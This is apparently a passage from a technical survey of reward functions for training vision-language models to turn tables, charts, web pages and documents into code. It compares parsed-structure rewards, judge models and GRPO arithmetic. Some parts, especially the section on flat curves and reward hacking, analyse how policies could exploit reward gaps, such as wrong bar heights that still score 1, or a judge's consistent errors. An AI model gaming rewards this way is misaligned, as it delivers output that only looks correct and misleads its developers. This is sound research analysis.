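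$$R_{\text{struct}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{TEDS-Struct} > 0.9], \qquad R_{\text{visual}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{CW-SSIM} > 0.6].$$

Code that fails to convert or compile gets 0 for the reward in question.

CW-SSIM is a variant of SSIM that they adapted to black-and-white tables. It cuts each image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and computes an average and three differences (horizontal, vertical and diagonal) for each block. This gives four smaller images $c^A$, $c^H$, $c^V$ and $c^D$, and the score is the average SSIM over the four:

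$$\text{CW-SSIM}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i \in \{A,H,V,D\}} \text{SSIM}(c^i_X, c^i_Y).$$

They use TEDS-Struct because full TEDS penalises harmless differences in LaTeX. In one of their examples, the reference wraps every cell in a pair of empty braces and the model's output omits them. The two tables look the same and score 0.98 on CW-SSIM and 1 on TEDS-Struct, but only 0.80 on TEDS. However, neither reward is good at catching wrong numbers. TEDS-Struct ignores them, and a wrong digit changes very few of the pixels that CW-SSIM compares.

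These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter VLM on 361 complex test tables:

| Training | CW-SSIM | TEDS | TEDS-Struct | Share that compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.581 | 0.848 | 0.905 | 0.989 |
| Structural reward | 0.593 | 0.861 | 0.916 | 0.989 |
| Visual reward | 0.606 | 0.861 | 0.913 | 0.989 |
| Both | 0.615 | 0.867 | 0.922 | 0.992 |

Each reward helped on its own, and using both worked best. The visual reward raised TEDS-Struct nearly as much as the structural reward did, while the structural reward raised CW-SSIM less than half as much as the visual reward did. On this evidence, the visual reward is slightly more useful alone. But the rewarded runs differ by one or two hundredths at most, and Huang and colleagues report only one run of each, so the ranking could easily change if the runs were repeated. The apparent gain in compilation comes from a single table (358 of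 361 compiled instead of 357).

Human assessors also preferred the model trained on both rewards. They compared four systems' outputs with the original and chose this model for 70 of 100 complex tables, against 56 for the SFT model. The votes add up to more than 100, presumably because of ties. Much of the performance still came from SFT, since one epoch of reinforcement learning without it reached a TEDS of only 0.688.

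The thresholds probably suit this model because they are close to its average scores after SFT, which means many groups contain both passes and failures. They are also quite lenient for large tables. A table of 20 rows and 9 columns has 201 nodes, and leaving out two rows gives an edit distance of 20. TEDS-Struct is then 0.9005, so the policy gets the full structural reward for a table with a tenth of its data missing.

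Parsing was the less computationally demanding part of this method. For the visual reward, Huang and colleagues had to convert every output to a PDF and then to an image, and this bottleneck is one reason they used so few tables.

### Intercepting the plotting calls

Charts don't come with a ready-made tree, but a chart program has to call a plotting library to draw anything. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, replace some of Matplotlib's functions with wrappers. When the program draws a label, for example, the wrapper records the text and passes the call on to the original function. They do this for the policy's code and for the reference code, and compare four things:

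- chart type, by F1
- text, by F1
- colours, by their distance in CIE Lab, a colour space in which distances roughly follow how different two colours look
- layout, by the numbers of rows and columns of subplots.

F1, the formula behind CDM, is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of items in the two lists. If the reference has 12 pieces of text and the policy draws 11, of which 10 match, the text score is 20/23, or 0.87. The rule-based reward is the average of the four scores.

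Because the wrappers record what the program draws, how it is written matters little. Seaborn draws through Matplotlib, so the correct Seaborn bar chart that edit similarity ranked below a wrong one should lose little reward here.

The reward depends only on what the wrappers record, though. It compares the content of labels but not their positions, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues show a chart with overlapping text that gets a full score of 1. The reward doesn't compare the plotted data either. If the bars should have heights 3, 5 and 2 and the policy draws 3, 5 and 4, the axis labels stay the same because the tallest bar hasn't changed. Type, text, colour and layout all match, so the wrong chart would also score 1.

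To cover these gaps, they add a judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which looks at both images and gives up to 100 points for six qualities, including the data and clarity. The table shows results on the ChartMimic benchmark when the policy gets one attempt per chart. All trained runs also include a small format reward.

| Reward | Code that runs (%) | Rule-based score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
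| None (after SFT) | not reported | 75.2 | not reported |
| Rules only | 95.0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| Judge only | 95.5 | 78.2 | 83.8 |
| Both, in similar proportions | 95.5 | 84.2 | 85.3 |

Each reward mainly improved the score closest to it. The rule-based score is the same measure as the rule-based reward, so its rise to 84.8 shows that the policy learned to increase that reward. GPT-4o's lower score for that run better indicates what the rules miss. Training on the judge alone raised the rule-based score by only 3 points, which suggests that the judge misses many wrong labels and colours that a program finds easily.

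Serving the judge also took 32 H200 GPUs in addition to the 128 that trained the policy, while the rule-based reward only requires running the code.

### A language model as the parser

Wrappers for Matplotlib are no help with SVG or HTML. Zheng and colleagues, whose system UniCoder writes all three, use a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, as a parser for every format. It reads the code and returns a list of attributes. Applied to the policy's code it gives $A_{\text{gen}}$, and applied to the reference code it gives $A_{\text{gt}}$. The reward is the share of reference attributes that the policy reproduced:

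$$R_{\text{attr}} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_{\text{gen}}} \mathbb{1}[a \in A_{\text{gt}}]}{|A_{\text{gt}}| + \epsilon}.$$

If the reference has six labels and four colours, and the policy gets all the labels and one colour right, the reward is 0.7. The full reward also includes a render-success term and the CLIP similarity of the two images.

Removing the attribute reward shows how much it adds. All rows are for an 8-billion-parameter VLM, and the last three columns come from the Design2Code web page benchmark:

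| Training | Charts: details | Charts: overall | Icons | Pages: position | Pages: colour | Pages: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 66.8 | 70.7 | 0.852 | 0.855 | 0.968 |
| Without the attribute reward | 70.4 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 0.875 | 0.870 | 0.972 |
| Full reward | 76.1 | 74.4 | 82.3 | 0.925 | 0.908 | 0.975 |

The attribute reward accounts for nearly half of the improvement on chart details and about half on icons. Some of the chart gain comes from code running successfully more often (86.4 percent of the time instead of 83.2). Text on web pages had little room to improve because it was already almost perfect.

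The gain in position is harder to explain. The paper lists axis limits and page styles among the attributes, but the extractor prompt in its appendix covers only text and colours. If Zheng and colleagues used that prompt in training, the attribute reward does not cover position. The policy may place elements better as a side effect of reproducing them correctly, or part of the gain may be variation between runs.

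The formula measures recall alone. A policy that writes the six correct labels and four correct colours along with 30 wrong ones still gets 1, which is the same fault as dividing box overlaps by the number of reference boxes. F1, as in *MM-ReCoder*, would penalise the surplus. An extractor that reads code without running it can also miss a colour that the program computes, or credit a label in a line that never executes. (Scores from these two projects are not comparable, even though both use ChartMimic. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 56.2 for details in one paper and 39.9 in the other.)

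### Matching blocks on a web page

A web page's text can be parsed from its HTML, but the text's position depends on how the browser renders it. *Design2Code* (2024) finds text blocks in a similar way to CDM. It gives each piece of text in the source its own colour, takes two extra screenshots and looks for the coloured pixels, which avoids the errors of text-recognition software. It then pairs the blocks of the two pages so that their texts match as closely as possible, and drops pairs with a text similarity below 0.5. Because one page may split a paragraph that the other keeps whole, it also tries merging neighbouring blocks.

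*ScreenCoder* (2025) uses measures of this kind as a GRPO reward:

$$R = \lambda_1 \frac{A_{\text{match}}}{A_{\text{union}}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{text}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{pos}}.$$

The first term is the area of the matched blocks divided by the area that all blocks cover together. The second measures how many characters the matched texts share, and the third compares the positions of their centres. (Zheng and colleagues describe this reward as a pixel error, but ScreenCoder's own paper gives the formula above.)

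These definitions have two weaknesses. First, large blocks dominate the area term. If the blocks on a page cover 400,000 pixels, leaving out a "Buy" button of 120 by 40 pixels lowers that term by only about 0.012, even though the page no longer serves its purpose. Second, the text term for texts $r$ and $g$ is $2|r \cap g|/(|r| + |g|)$. If it counts shared characters regardless of their order, "$12.50" and "$15.20" score 1 because they contain the same characters.

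ScreenCoder's reward has no term for colour, but one could be modelled on the scoring in *UI2App* (2026), a benchmark for generated web applications. It scores each matched pair's text colour as $1 - \Delta E/100$, where $\Delta E$ is a measure of perceived colour difference, and its position as 1 minus the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. A block that sits 5 percent of the page width too far to the right gets 0.95 for position. *WebRenderBench* (2025) trains with a reward that measures the consistency of layout and style on the rendered pages, and reports substantial improvements on complex real pages.

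### Order and completeness in documents

A transcribed page has structure too, even if it is mostly plain text. *Infinity Parser* adds two terms to its edit-distance reward. It splits the output and the reference into paragraphs, pairs them with the Hungarian algorithm and averages the edit similarity of the pairs. This average doesn't fall when the policy omits a paragraph, because an omitted paragraph has no pair. A count term therefore compares the number of paragraphs $\hat N$ with the number $N$ in the reference, and an order term counts the pairs of paragraphs in the wrong order, $D$:

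$$R_{\text{count}} = 1 - \frac{|N - \hat N|}{N}, \qquad R_{\text{order}} = 1 - \frac{D}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

The reward is the sum of the three terms. On a page with four paragraphs, swapping the second and third puts one pair out of six in the wrong order and gives 1 + 1 + 0.83 = 2.83. Leaving out the last paragraph gives 1 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.75.

The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM on 43,000 documents with each version of the reward. The table shows its error on OmniDocBench, where lower is better:

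| Training | English | Chinese | Average over nine page types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.265 | 0.183 |
| SFT | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.159 |
| Edit distance | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.156 |
| Edit distance and count | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.112 |
| All three terms | 0.141 | 0.197 | 0.104 |
| SFT, then all three terms | 0.163 | 0.195 | 0.092 |

Counting paragraphs brought most of the improvement in the last column, though it is about the simplest structural check possible. The order term helped mainly on English pages and made little difference on Chinese ones. The model also got better at tables without any reward designed for them. Its TEDS on PubTabNet, Zhong and colleagues' collection of tables from medical articles, was 91.8, up from 81.6 for the untrained model.

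Poznanski and colleagues object to edit distance even in this improved form. They argue that it penalises harmless differences and also gives partial credit for wrong output. If a caption lands in the middle of a passage, or two halves of a passage change places, edit distance still gives credit because most of the characters are there, whereas a pass-or-fail test of sentence order gives 0.

The obvious difficulty is that someone has to write the tests. The ones in their benchmark took hours of work by hand, so for training they generated tests automatically:

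1. Claude Sonnet 4 looks at a page from a real document and describes its layout.
2. It writes an HTML page that resembles the original, then corrects it after seeing how it renders.
3. A program reads the HTML and creates tests. Text inside a header tag must not appear in the transcription, formulas must render correctly, and randomly chosen table cells must have the right neighbours.

The policy sees the rendered HTML page instead of the original. If Claude misreads a word, the mistake appears in both the rendered page and the tests, so the tests remain correct. The method produced 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, about 14 per page, and cost roughly $0.12 per page. The policy transcribes each page 28 times during training. Other tests check that the output has no long repetitions, and two small format rewards check that it ends properly and begins with the required information about the page.

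The improvement from 78.5 to 82.4 on their benchmark included a change in the SFT data. Separating out that change gives a clearer view of the reinforcement learning:

| Model | Overall | Tables | Mathematical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 78.5 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| SFT on the new data | 78.3 | 77.9 | 70.8 |
| Then unit-test rewards, average of six models | 82.4 | 84.9 | 83.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 5 of the 12 points gained on tables. On mathematical papers, the last stage added 12 points, more than the overall comparison suggests. These gains also include the effect of averaging six models, and the benchmark uses the same kinds of test as the reward.

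It is less clear that unit tests are a better reward than edit distance. *Infinity Parser* reports 82.5 on the same benchmark, practically the same as Poznanski and colleagues' result, and 85.0 on tables. Its model is worse at leaving out headers and footers (88.7 against 96.1), which the unit tests check directly, and better on long passages in tiny print (86.4 against 81.9). Poznanski and colleagues used far fewer pages for reinforcement learning, though they had already run SFT on 268,000 pages. Their argument about wrong output earning partial credit is convincing, but nobody has trained the same model on the same pages once with each reward.

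### Getting the reference, and using the located error

Unlike rewards that compare images, most of the rewards above need the code behind the image. Huang and colleagues could collect this code because many scientists publish the LaTeX source of their papers, and Poznanski and colleagues had a model write it. For a chart in a scanned report, the source code is usually lost. A developer could have a model reconstruct it, but the reconstruction may contain errors. The developer would then have to accept those errors in the reference or, as Poznanski and colleagues do, train on an image rendered from the model's code, so that the image and code match.

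Most of these methods also waste their main advantage, which is that a parser can locate specific errors, such as a missing third row or one wrong label. The reward function adds everything up into one number, so a correct header gets the same training signal as the broken row below it.

*CSPO* (2026), another method for turning table images into LaTeX, parses the code into package imports, structure, cell appearance, captions, alignment and line style. A strong language model grades each component, and the method assigns credit to each separately, so a wrong line style need not count against a correct caption. This has the same aim as scoring each drawing command in SVG, but it doesn't require unfinished code to run. It takes more compute than parsing alone, since a large model has to grade every part of every rollout.

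## Rewards from a model that compares the two images

A VLM can compare any two images, so it can serve as a judge model even when the target is a scanned chart with no available code for a parser to read. The training program renders the policy's code, gives the judge the result and the target, and converts the judge's reply into a reward. This method doesn't need a separate parser for each format. But the judge has to detect small differences between two nearly identical images, which general VLMs do poorly, and its mistakes become errors in the reward.

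### A prompted judge in RRVF

The simplest judge is an existing VLM prompted to give a similarity score. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Only with Images*, used Qwen2.5-VL-72B this way to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their method, RRVF (Reasoning-Rendering-Visual-Feedback), relies on the idea that checking whether two images match is much easier than writing code that draws one of them. The training set contains 1,800 charts and 2,000 web page screenshots, without their code.

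The large model also provides feedback during a rollout. The policy has up to four turns to submit draft code, receive a description of how the rendered draft differs from the target, and revise. In one example, the first draft of a pie chart lacked the slice pulled out from the centre. The second added the slice but used the wrong colours, and the third fixed most of the colours. The similarity score rose from 75 to 83 to 85.

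The reward for the whole rollout is

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{vision}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{format}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{tool}}.$$

$R_{\text{vision}}$ is the judge's score for the final picture. $R_{\text{format}}$ penalises a broken template or code that doesn't run. $R_{\text{tool}}$ gives 1/3 for each successful request for feedback, up to a maximum of 1. It also gives 1 if the similarity exceeds 0.95, regardless of the number of requests, so the policy isn't penalised for getting the picture right early.

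The judge's score has by far the smallest weight. Going from no similarity to perfect similarity adds 0.2 to the reward, less than one extra request for feedback adds. Once every rollout in a group earns the other two terms in full, those terms cancel and the judge's score determines the advantages. Until then, the policy mainly learns to write code that runs and to ask for feedback.

The results fit this description. The table shows scores on ChartMimic, where each trained model gets a single attempt without feedback:

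| Training | Code that runs (%) | Text | Layout | Chart type | Colour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 30.0 | 55.8 | 36.5 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| SFT on reference code | 69.0 | 57.0 | 63.6 | 60.5 | 51.9 | 60.2 |
| RRVF | 97.8 | 62.5 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 46.4 | 64.4 |

RRVF has the best overall score, but the SFT model scores higher on chart types and colours even though nearly a third of its programs fail. If failed programs count as 0 in these averages, the programs that run score about 87 overall after SFT and 66 after RRVF. The SFT model's working programs may be for easier charts, but a gap this large suggests that RRVF improved reliability more than accuracy.

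On Plot2Code, a benchmark of 132 charts that neither model trained on, RRVF raised the share of programs that run from 70.5 to 96.2 percent and GPT-4o's average rating across all programs from 3.40 to 4.44 out of 10. Among working programs, however, the rating fell from 4.82 to 4.61 and the text score from 50.8 to 41.5.

Chen, Shen and colleagues explain that a model whose code runs more often is scored on harder charts. This could account for the ratings. If the 93 charts that already worked kept their average, the 34 additional ones would need to average 4.0. For text, the additional charts would need to average only 16, compared with 51 for the others, so it seems more likely that text also got somewhat worse on charts the model could already draw.

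On web pages, the policy learned from screenshots alone, and GPT-4o's score rose from 84.2 to 91.5. On charts, the policy kept making malformed requests for feedback, so it first needed supervised fine-tuning on 1,913 example dialogues from GPT-4o. The description "only with images" is therefore not quite accurate for charts.

The trained policy also scored higher on ChartMimic than its 72-billion-parameter judge (64.4 against 47.3), so a judge doesn't have to be good at a task to be useful for training, but it does have to detect the errors. Tang, Zhang and colleagues used the same judge for *MM-ReCoder*, where training on its score alone did little to improve labels and colours.

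### Training a judge to list errors

One response is to train the judge for the job. The developers of *Visual-ERM* did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model small enough to run cheaply during reinforcement learning:

1. They collected images of charts, tables and SVG drawings, along with the code behind them, from public datasets.
2. They made flawed versions of the code. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-VL-235B injected errors of chosen types, and Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed some of the images and made its own mistakes. Injected errors cover the types systematically, while the 8-billion-parameter model's mistakes resemble those of a policy in training.
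3. They rendered the flawed code and paired each picture with the original.
4. GPT-5-mini listed the differences in each pair, with a category, location, description and severity for each. Filters removed claims about regions that the rendered picture doesn't contain and claims that conflict with the reference code.
5. They used SFT to teach Qwen3-VL-8B to write these lists, with 104,000 pairs for charts, 125,000 for tables and 111,000 for SVG.

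Severity runs from 1 to 3. For charts, a slightly different shade of colour counts as 1, a missing axis label as 2, and the wrong chart type or a reversed trend as 3.

### From a list of errors to an advantage

Let $S_i$ be the sum of the severities for rollout $i$, and let $M$ be the largest such sum in the batch for the same task. A rollout whose code renders gets

$$r_i = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{S_i}{M}\right).$$

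The first 1 is the render-success term. Code that doesn't render loses this point and produces no picture to compare, so its total is presumably 0. (The paper also adds a tiny constant to $M$ and clips the bracket to between 0 and 1. Clipping changes nothing, because $S_i$ is never larger than $M$.)

Dividing by $M$ puts the judge's score on the same scale as the render-success term. But it has no effect on a group in which every rollout renders. The mean reward of such a group is $2 - \bar S/M$, so

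$$r_i - \bar r = -\frac{S_i - \bar S}{M}, \qquad \sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_S}{M}, \qquad A_i = -\frac{S_i - \bar S}{\sigma_S}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $M$, so the policy gets the same update as it would from the negative sum of severities. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, one very bad image elsewhere in the batch shrinks the update for every group of that task.

$M$ also matters when some rollouts fail. Each row below is a group of four:

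| Sums of severities | Largest sum in the batch | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 10 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 | 1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 | 1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34 |
| 2, 4, 6, fails to render | 10 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 0 | 0.85, 0.57, 0.28, -1.70 |
| 2, 4, 6, fails to render | 20 | 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 0 | 0.70, 0.57, 0.45, -1.72 |

When the group contains a failed rollout, doubling $M$ cuts the gap between the best and worst pictures from 0.57 to 0.26. Failures were common only early in training. On tables, using the judge's score alone, without the render-success term, gave an average result of 79.0 instead of 79.5.

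Adding up severities also has drawbacks. Three slightly wrong shades lower the reward as much as one wrong chart type. Because the sums are whole numbers, a single false report can determine the advantages in a group. If four equally good pictures each have a true sum of 2 and the judge reports a minor error that isn't there in the last, that rollout gets an advantage of -1.73 and the others get 0.58.

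### The judge against DINO and TEDS

The developers ran GRPO with their judge, with a reward based on DINO features and, for tables, with a reward based on TEDS, the tree comparison. These are the average scores:

| Task and starting model | Before | DINO | TEDS | Visual-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | not tested | 78.0 |
| Charts, VinciCoder-8B after SFT | 67.4 | 72.5 | not tested | 77.5 |
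| Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| SVG, VinciCoder-8B after SFT | 87.9 | 86.3 | not tested | 91.6 |

(The abstract credits Visual-ERM with a gain of 4.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B on SVG. The table above gives 3.7 for a different starting model, and the appendix gives 5.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 64.2 to 69.4.)

The trained judge gave the best average in every row. This is good evidence for the judge, because half of each ChartMimic score comes from fixed rules, so the result can't be explained only by one model giving high scores to what another had rewarded. For Qwen3-VL-8B reproducing charts, the rule-based score was 62.7 before reinforcement learning, 71.1 with DINO and 74.4 with Visual-ERM. The average over five benchmarks of questions about charts and documents stayed within 0.2 points of its original 78.3, so the gains didn't come at the expense of other skills.

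The size of Visual-ERM's advantage over DINO depends on the task. On charts, the DINO reward improved Qwen3-VL-8B by 6.5 points, compared with 8.4 for Visual-ERM, and gave VinciCoder about half the gain that Visual-ERM did. On tables, the DINO reward made results worse. Tables consist mostly of small text, and DINO features are not very sensitive to it.

*Visual-ERM* concludes that fine-grained visual supervision is "both necessary and sufficient" for reinforcement learning on such tasks. The DINO results on charts contradict the claim of necessity, because a coarse reward achieved most of the improvement there. The comparison also leaves out two obvious alternatives, a parsed-structure reward for charts and an untrained judge. Without a run using an untrained judge, it can't show how much the judge's specialised training contributed.

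### Flat curves and reward hacking

The paper also argues that the older rewards are prone to reward hacking. When chart policies were trained on text-based and DINO rewards, the scores rose quickly and then levelled off, while the Visual-ERM score kept rising. The paper attributes the plateaus to the policy exploiting the reward.

A plateau alone doesn't show reward hacking, because the score may have saturated. A chart with several visible errors can already score above 0.99 on DINO similarity. The chart policies trained with DINO similarity also improved on ChartMimic, which suggests that the reward stopped providing useful signal, not that the policies hacked it.

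The case is stronger for TEDS on tables. There, the training reward rose steadily, but the test results were mixed:

| Measure | Before | TEDS reward | Visual-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench: TEDS | 78.9 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| OmniDocBench: TEDS-Struct | 83.9 | 82.9 | 86.3 |
| OmniDocBench: edit distance (lower is better) | 23.2 | 31.6 | 20.7 |
| olmOCR benchmark: tables | 75.3 | 78.6 | 78.1 |

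(A newer version of OmniDocBench gave the same pattern.)

With TEDS as the reward, the TEDS score barely improved and edit distance got much worse. The policy still seems to have learned something about tables, because its score on the olmOCR tests, which check whether cells have the right neighbours, rose by 3.3 points, slightly more than with Visual-ERM. The average fell only because of edit distance. Without the two edit-distance columns, it rises from 77.6 to 78.1 with TEDS and to 80.3 with Visual-ERM. TEDS was therefore a weak reward in this experiment, but calling its gains illusory is too strong.

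### How accurate the trained judge is

The developers also built VC-RewardBench, a test for judges with 1,335 image pairs: 595 of charts, 442 of SVG drawings and 298 of tables. Three commercial models listed the differences in each pair, and human reviewers merged and corrected the lists to make a reference list. A language model matches the errors a judge reports to this list to calculate an F1 score. A second score is the correlation between the judge's total severity and the reference total.

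| Judge | F1: charts | F1: tables | F1: SVG | F1: all | Correlation: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 3.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, untrained | 28.0 | 35.7 | 19.4 | 29.5 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.1 | 39.3 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 38.5 | 48.1 | 33.3 | 40.6 | 53.4 |
| Visual-ERM | 39.9 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 58.4 |

(F1 here uses strict matching. All values are multiplied by 100.)

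An F1 of 42.1 is the best in the table but still low. If a picture has five errors and the judge reports five, two of them correctly, the F1 is 40. Rewards from this judge still trained better policies than DINO or TEDS did. GRPO only needs rollouts to be in roughly the right order, and mistakes that vary randomly from picture to picture partly cancel over thousands of groups. Errors that the judge makes consistently remain, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

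The reward uses only the total severity, so the correlation is more relevant to training than F1. Over all pairs, Visual-ERM's correlation is barely higher than the untrained 235-billion-parameter model's. The difference is larger within each task, with 61.2 against 47.2 on charts and 74.8 against 56.2 on tables. But even within a task, the correlation is computed across pictures of different targets. GRPO depends on ranking several attempts at the same target, which VC-RewardBench doesn't measure.

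The benchmark may also favour Visual-ERM a little. GPT-5-mini, which labelled the training data, was one of the three models that wrote the benchmark's first lists. The main results are also the same as those reported with GPT-5-mini as the matcher, although the paper states that it plays no role in evaluation. Changing the matcher made little difference, with overall F1 between 40.8 and 43.0 for four models. The human review should have reduced any bias in the lists, but probably didn't eliminate it.

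A judge that explains its score can also help without further training of the policy. When Qwen3-VL-8B used the judge's list of errors to revise its chart code three times, its average rose from 69.6 to 77.6, almost as high as after reinforcement learning (78.0). When the model criticised its own output instead, the average fell to 65.7. Combining reinforcement learning with the judge's feedback gave 81.1. Reinforcement learning adds no work when the model is used, whereas each revision requires another program, another render and another call to the judge.

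### The cost of a judge

One might expect an 8-billion-parameter judge to be much slower than an image encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, but *Visual-ERM* reports the opposite:

| Reward | Hours per training step | Hours for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules such as TEDS | 0.15 | 15 |
| Visual-ERM | 0.17 | 17 |
| DINOv2 | 0.24 | 24 |

DINOv2 was slow because the developers used VinciCoder's tiles, and the encoder has to process every one of them.

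These times exclude the work of making the judge, which included labeling 340,000 pairs with GPT-5-mini and running three passes of SFT. They also don't reflect how many extra GPUs served each reward. Large prompted judges need a lot of hardware. RRVF ran its judge on eight A100 GPUs, as many as it used to train the policy.

### Asking questions instead of asking for a score

A judge can also answer specific questions about the policy's picture. In *CharTide*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write ten questions with answers for each training chart, on topics such as titles, legends and trends, and allowed some error in numerical answers. A frozen VLM, Qwen3-VL-30B, first answered the questions from the original chart. They discarded charts on which it got fewer than nine right, since it evidently couldn't read them, and kept about 20,000 of 30,000. During training, the same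 VLM answered the questions from the policy's chart, and the reward was the share of correct answers plus a weighted similarity score from WebSSL, an image encoder trained on web images.

Averaging many answers limits the effect of any one mistake. If the judge gets each question wrong 10 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the standard deviation of the ten-question score is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/10}$, or about 0.095. Each question is worth 0.1, so the reward can distinguish charts that differ by several answers, but not reliably charts that differ by one.

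The errors this reward can detect also depend on which questions are asked. If the bars should have heights 3, 5 and 2 and the policy draws 3, 9 and 2, the second bar is tallest in both charts, so asking which bar is tallest doesn't reveal the error. Asking for the height of the second bar does.

Zheng, He and colleagues compared this reward with a prompted judge that gives an overall score, using the same VLM for both. The policy is a 7-billion-parameter model, and the benchmark is ChartMimic:

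| Reward | Code that runs (%) | Rule-based score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 94.3 | 79.3 | 86.4 |
| Overall score from the judge | 95.5 | 79.9 | 89.0 |
| Questions | 96.5 | 80.4 | 89.3 |
| WebSSL similarity | 96.4 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| WebSSL similarity and overall score | 96.0 | 80.3 | 90.9 |
| WebSSL similarity and questions | 96.7 | 81.7 | 91.6 |

The prompted judge did slightly worse than the image encoder when each was the only reward, whereas Visual-ERM did better than DINO on charts. Training the judge may explain the difference, but the two projects also used different encoders and policies.

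When the judge's overall score was added to WebSSL similarity, the rule-based score fell by 0.2 and the share of working code fell by 0.4 points, or two or three charts out of 600, while GPT-4o's score rose by 1.1. The paper takes the small drops as confirmation that such scores are noisy and hinder training, but they are weak evidence for that. Combining an encoder with questions does seem to work better than combining it with the overall score, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on the three measures.

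*AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains VLMs to write slides, posters and dashboards in HTML. The policy gets a text prompt and a picture from an image generator, which it uses as a guide to style and layout rather than reproducing it. The picture may contain wrong text or numbers, and a similarity reward would teach the policy to copy those errors. *AesCode* therefore converts the prompt and picture into a graph of elements, properties and relations, and derives yes-or-no questions from it. A VLM answers these from the rendered page, and the share of yes answers becomes one of seven rewards. The other six are rule-based checks of features such as required text and chart data.

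They kept these six checks and changed only the judge's part. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are scores for visual quality out of 100:

| Reward added to the rule-based checks | Visual quality |
|---|---|
| None | 68.1 |
| Overall score from a VLM | 68.9 |
| CLIP similarity | 70.5 |
| Questions written directly from the prompt and picture | 72.6 |
| Questions derived from the graph | 75.8 |

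Using an overall score as the reward added less than a point, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the score being sparse and unstable. Using questions added 4.5 points, and deriving them from the graph added another 3.2. When people checked the VLM's answers to the training questions, the majority agreed with 89.3 percent of them.

The measure of visual quality may favour the question-based reward, however, because it is itself a checklist of about 36 yes-or-no questions per page, answered by a VLM. The improvement is unlikely to be only an artefact, since the evaluation questions come from the prompt alone and the scores agree with people's choices between two pages 81 percent of the time. But the human comparison of finished pages was between the larger AesCode model and GPT-5.5, and did not include policies trained on the other rewards.

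## Combining the terms and setting up the training run

Rewards for vision-to-code usually add several scores. Fu and colleagues, for instance, train their chart-to-code model on the sum of five: output format, agreement between the reasoning and the code, chart attributes parsed from the code, whether the code runs, and similarity of the rendered image. GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so a term's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within the group.

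### What a failed render scores

Code that crashes produces no image, so developers have to decide what it scores. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *OpusAnimation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM to write animated charts in HTML and JavaScript. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks the code against about ten questions and the rendered video against about ten more. The reward combines the two shares of requirements met:

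$$R = w_{\text{code}}\, s_{\text{code}} + w_{\text{video}}\, s_{\text{video}}.$$

If the code yields no video, both scores are -0.25, so with weights that add up to 1, the combined reward is also -0.25. A rollout that renders but meets no requirement gets 0.

An alternative is a separate render-success term, such as the 1 point in *Visual-ERM*. Under GRPO, the two designs differ only in the size of the gap they put between rendered and failed rollouts. Suppose rendering earns a bonus of $c$ and a failed rollout gets 0. Subtracting $c$ from every reward in the group leaves the advantages unchanged. The rendered rollouts then have only their visual scores, and the failed one has $-c$. A bonus of 1 point is thus equivalent to a penalty of -1, and Li, Yang and colleagues' penalty is equivalent to a bonus of 0.25.

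The size of this gap matters most early in training, when the pictures are still poor. The table shows the advantages in a group where three rollouts have visual scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and the fourth fails.

| Gap between a failure and a score of 0 | Score 0 | Score 0.1 | Score 0.2 | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | -0.90 | 0.30 | 1.51 | -0.90 |
| 0.25 | -0.07 | 0.52 | 1.12 | -1.57 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.78 | -1.71 |

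If code that crashes carries no penalty, it scores the same as code that draws a worthless picture. If the penalty is a full point, training reinforces even the worthless picture and only weakly prefers the best one. A small penalty ranks all four outputs correctly and keeps a clear difference between the pictures. This argument rests on arithmetic, as the ablation study in *OpusAnimation* varies the training data and the weights but not the size of the penalty.

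### When one score drowns out the others

As in the VinciCoder example, one failed render can obscure quality differences among successful ones. Suppose three rollouts render with visual scores of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.86, the fourth fails, and a successful render adds 1 point to the reward. The rewards are 1.90, 1.94, 1.86 and 0, with a mean of 1.425 and a standard deviation of 0.823. The advantages are 0.58, 0.63, 0.53 and -1.73, so differences in visual quality have little effect on them compared with whether the rollout rendered.

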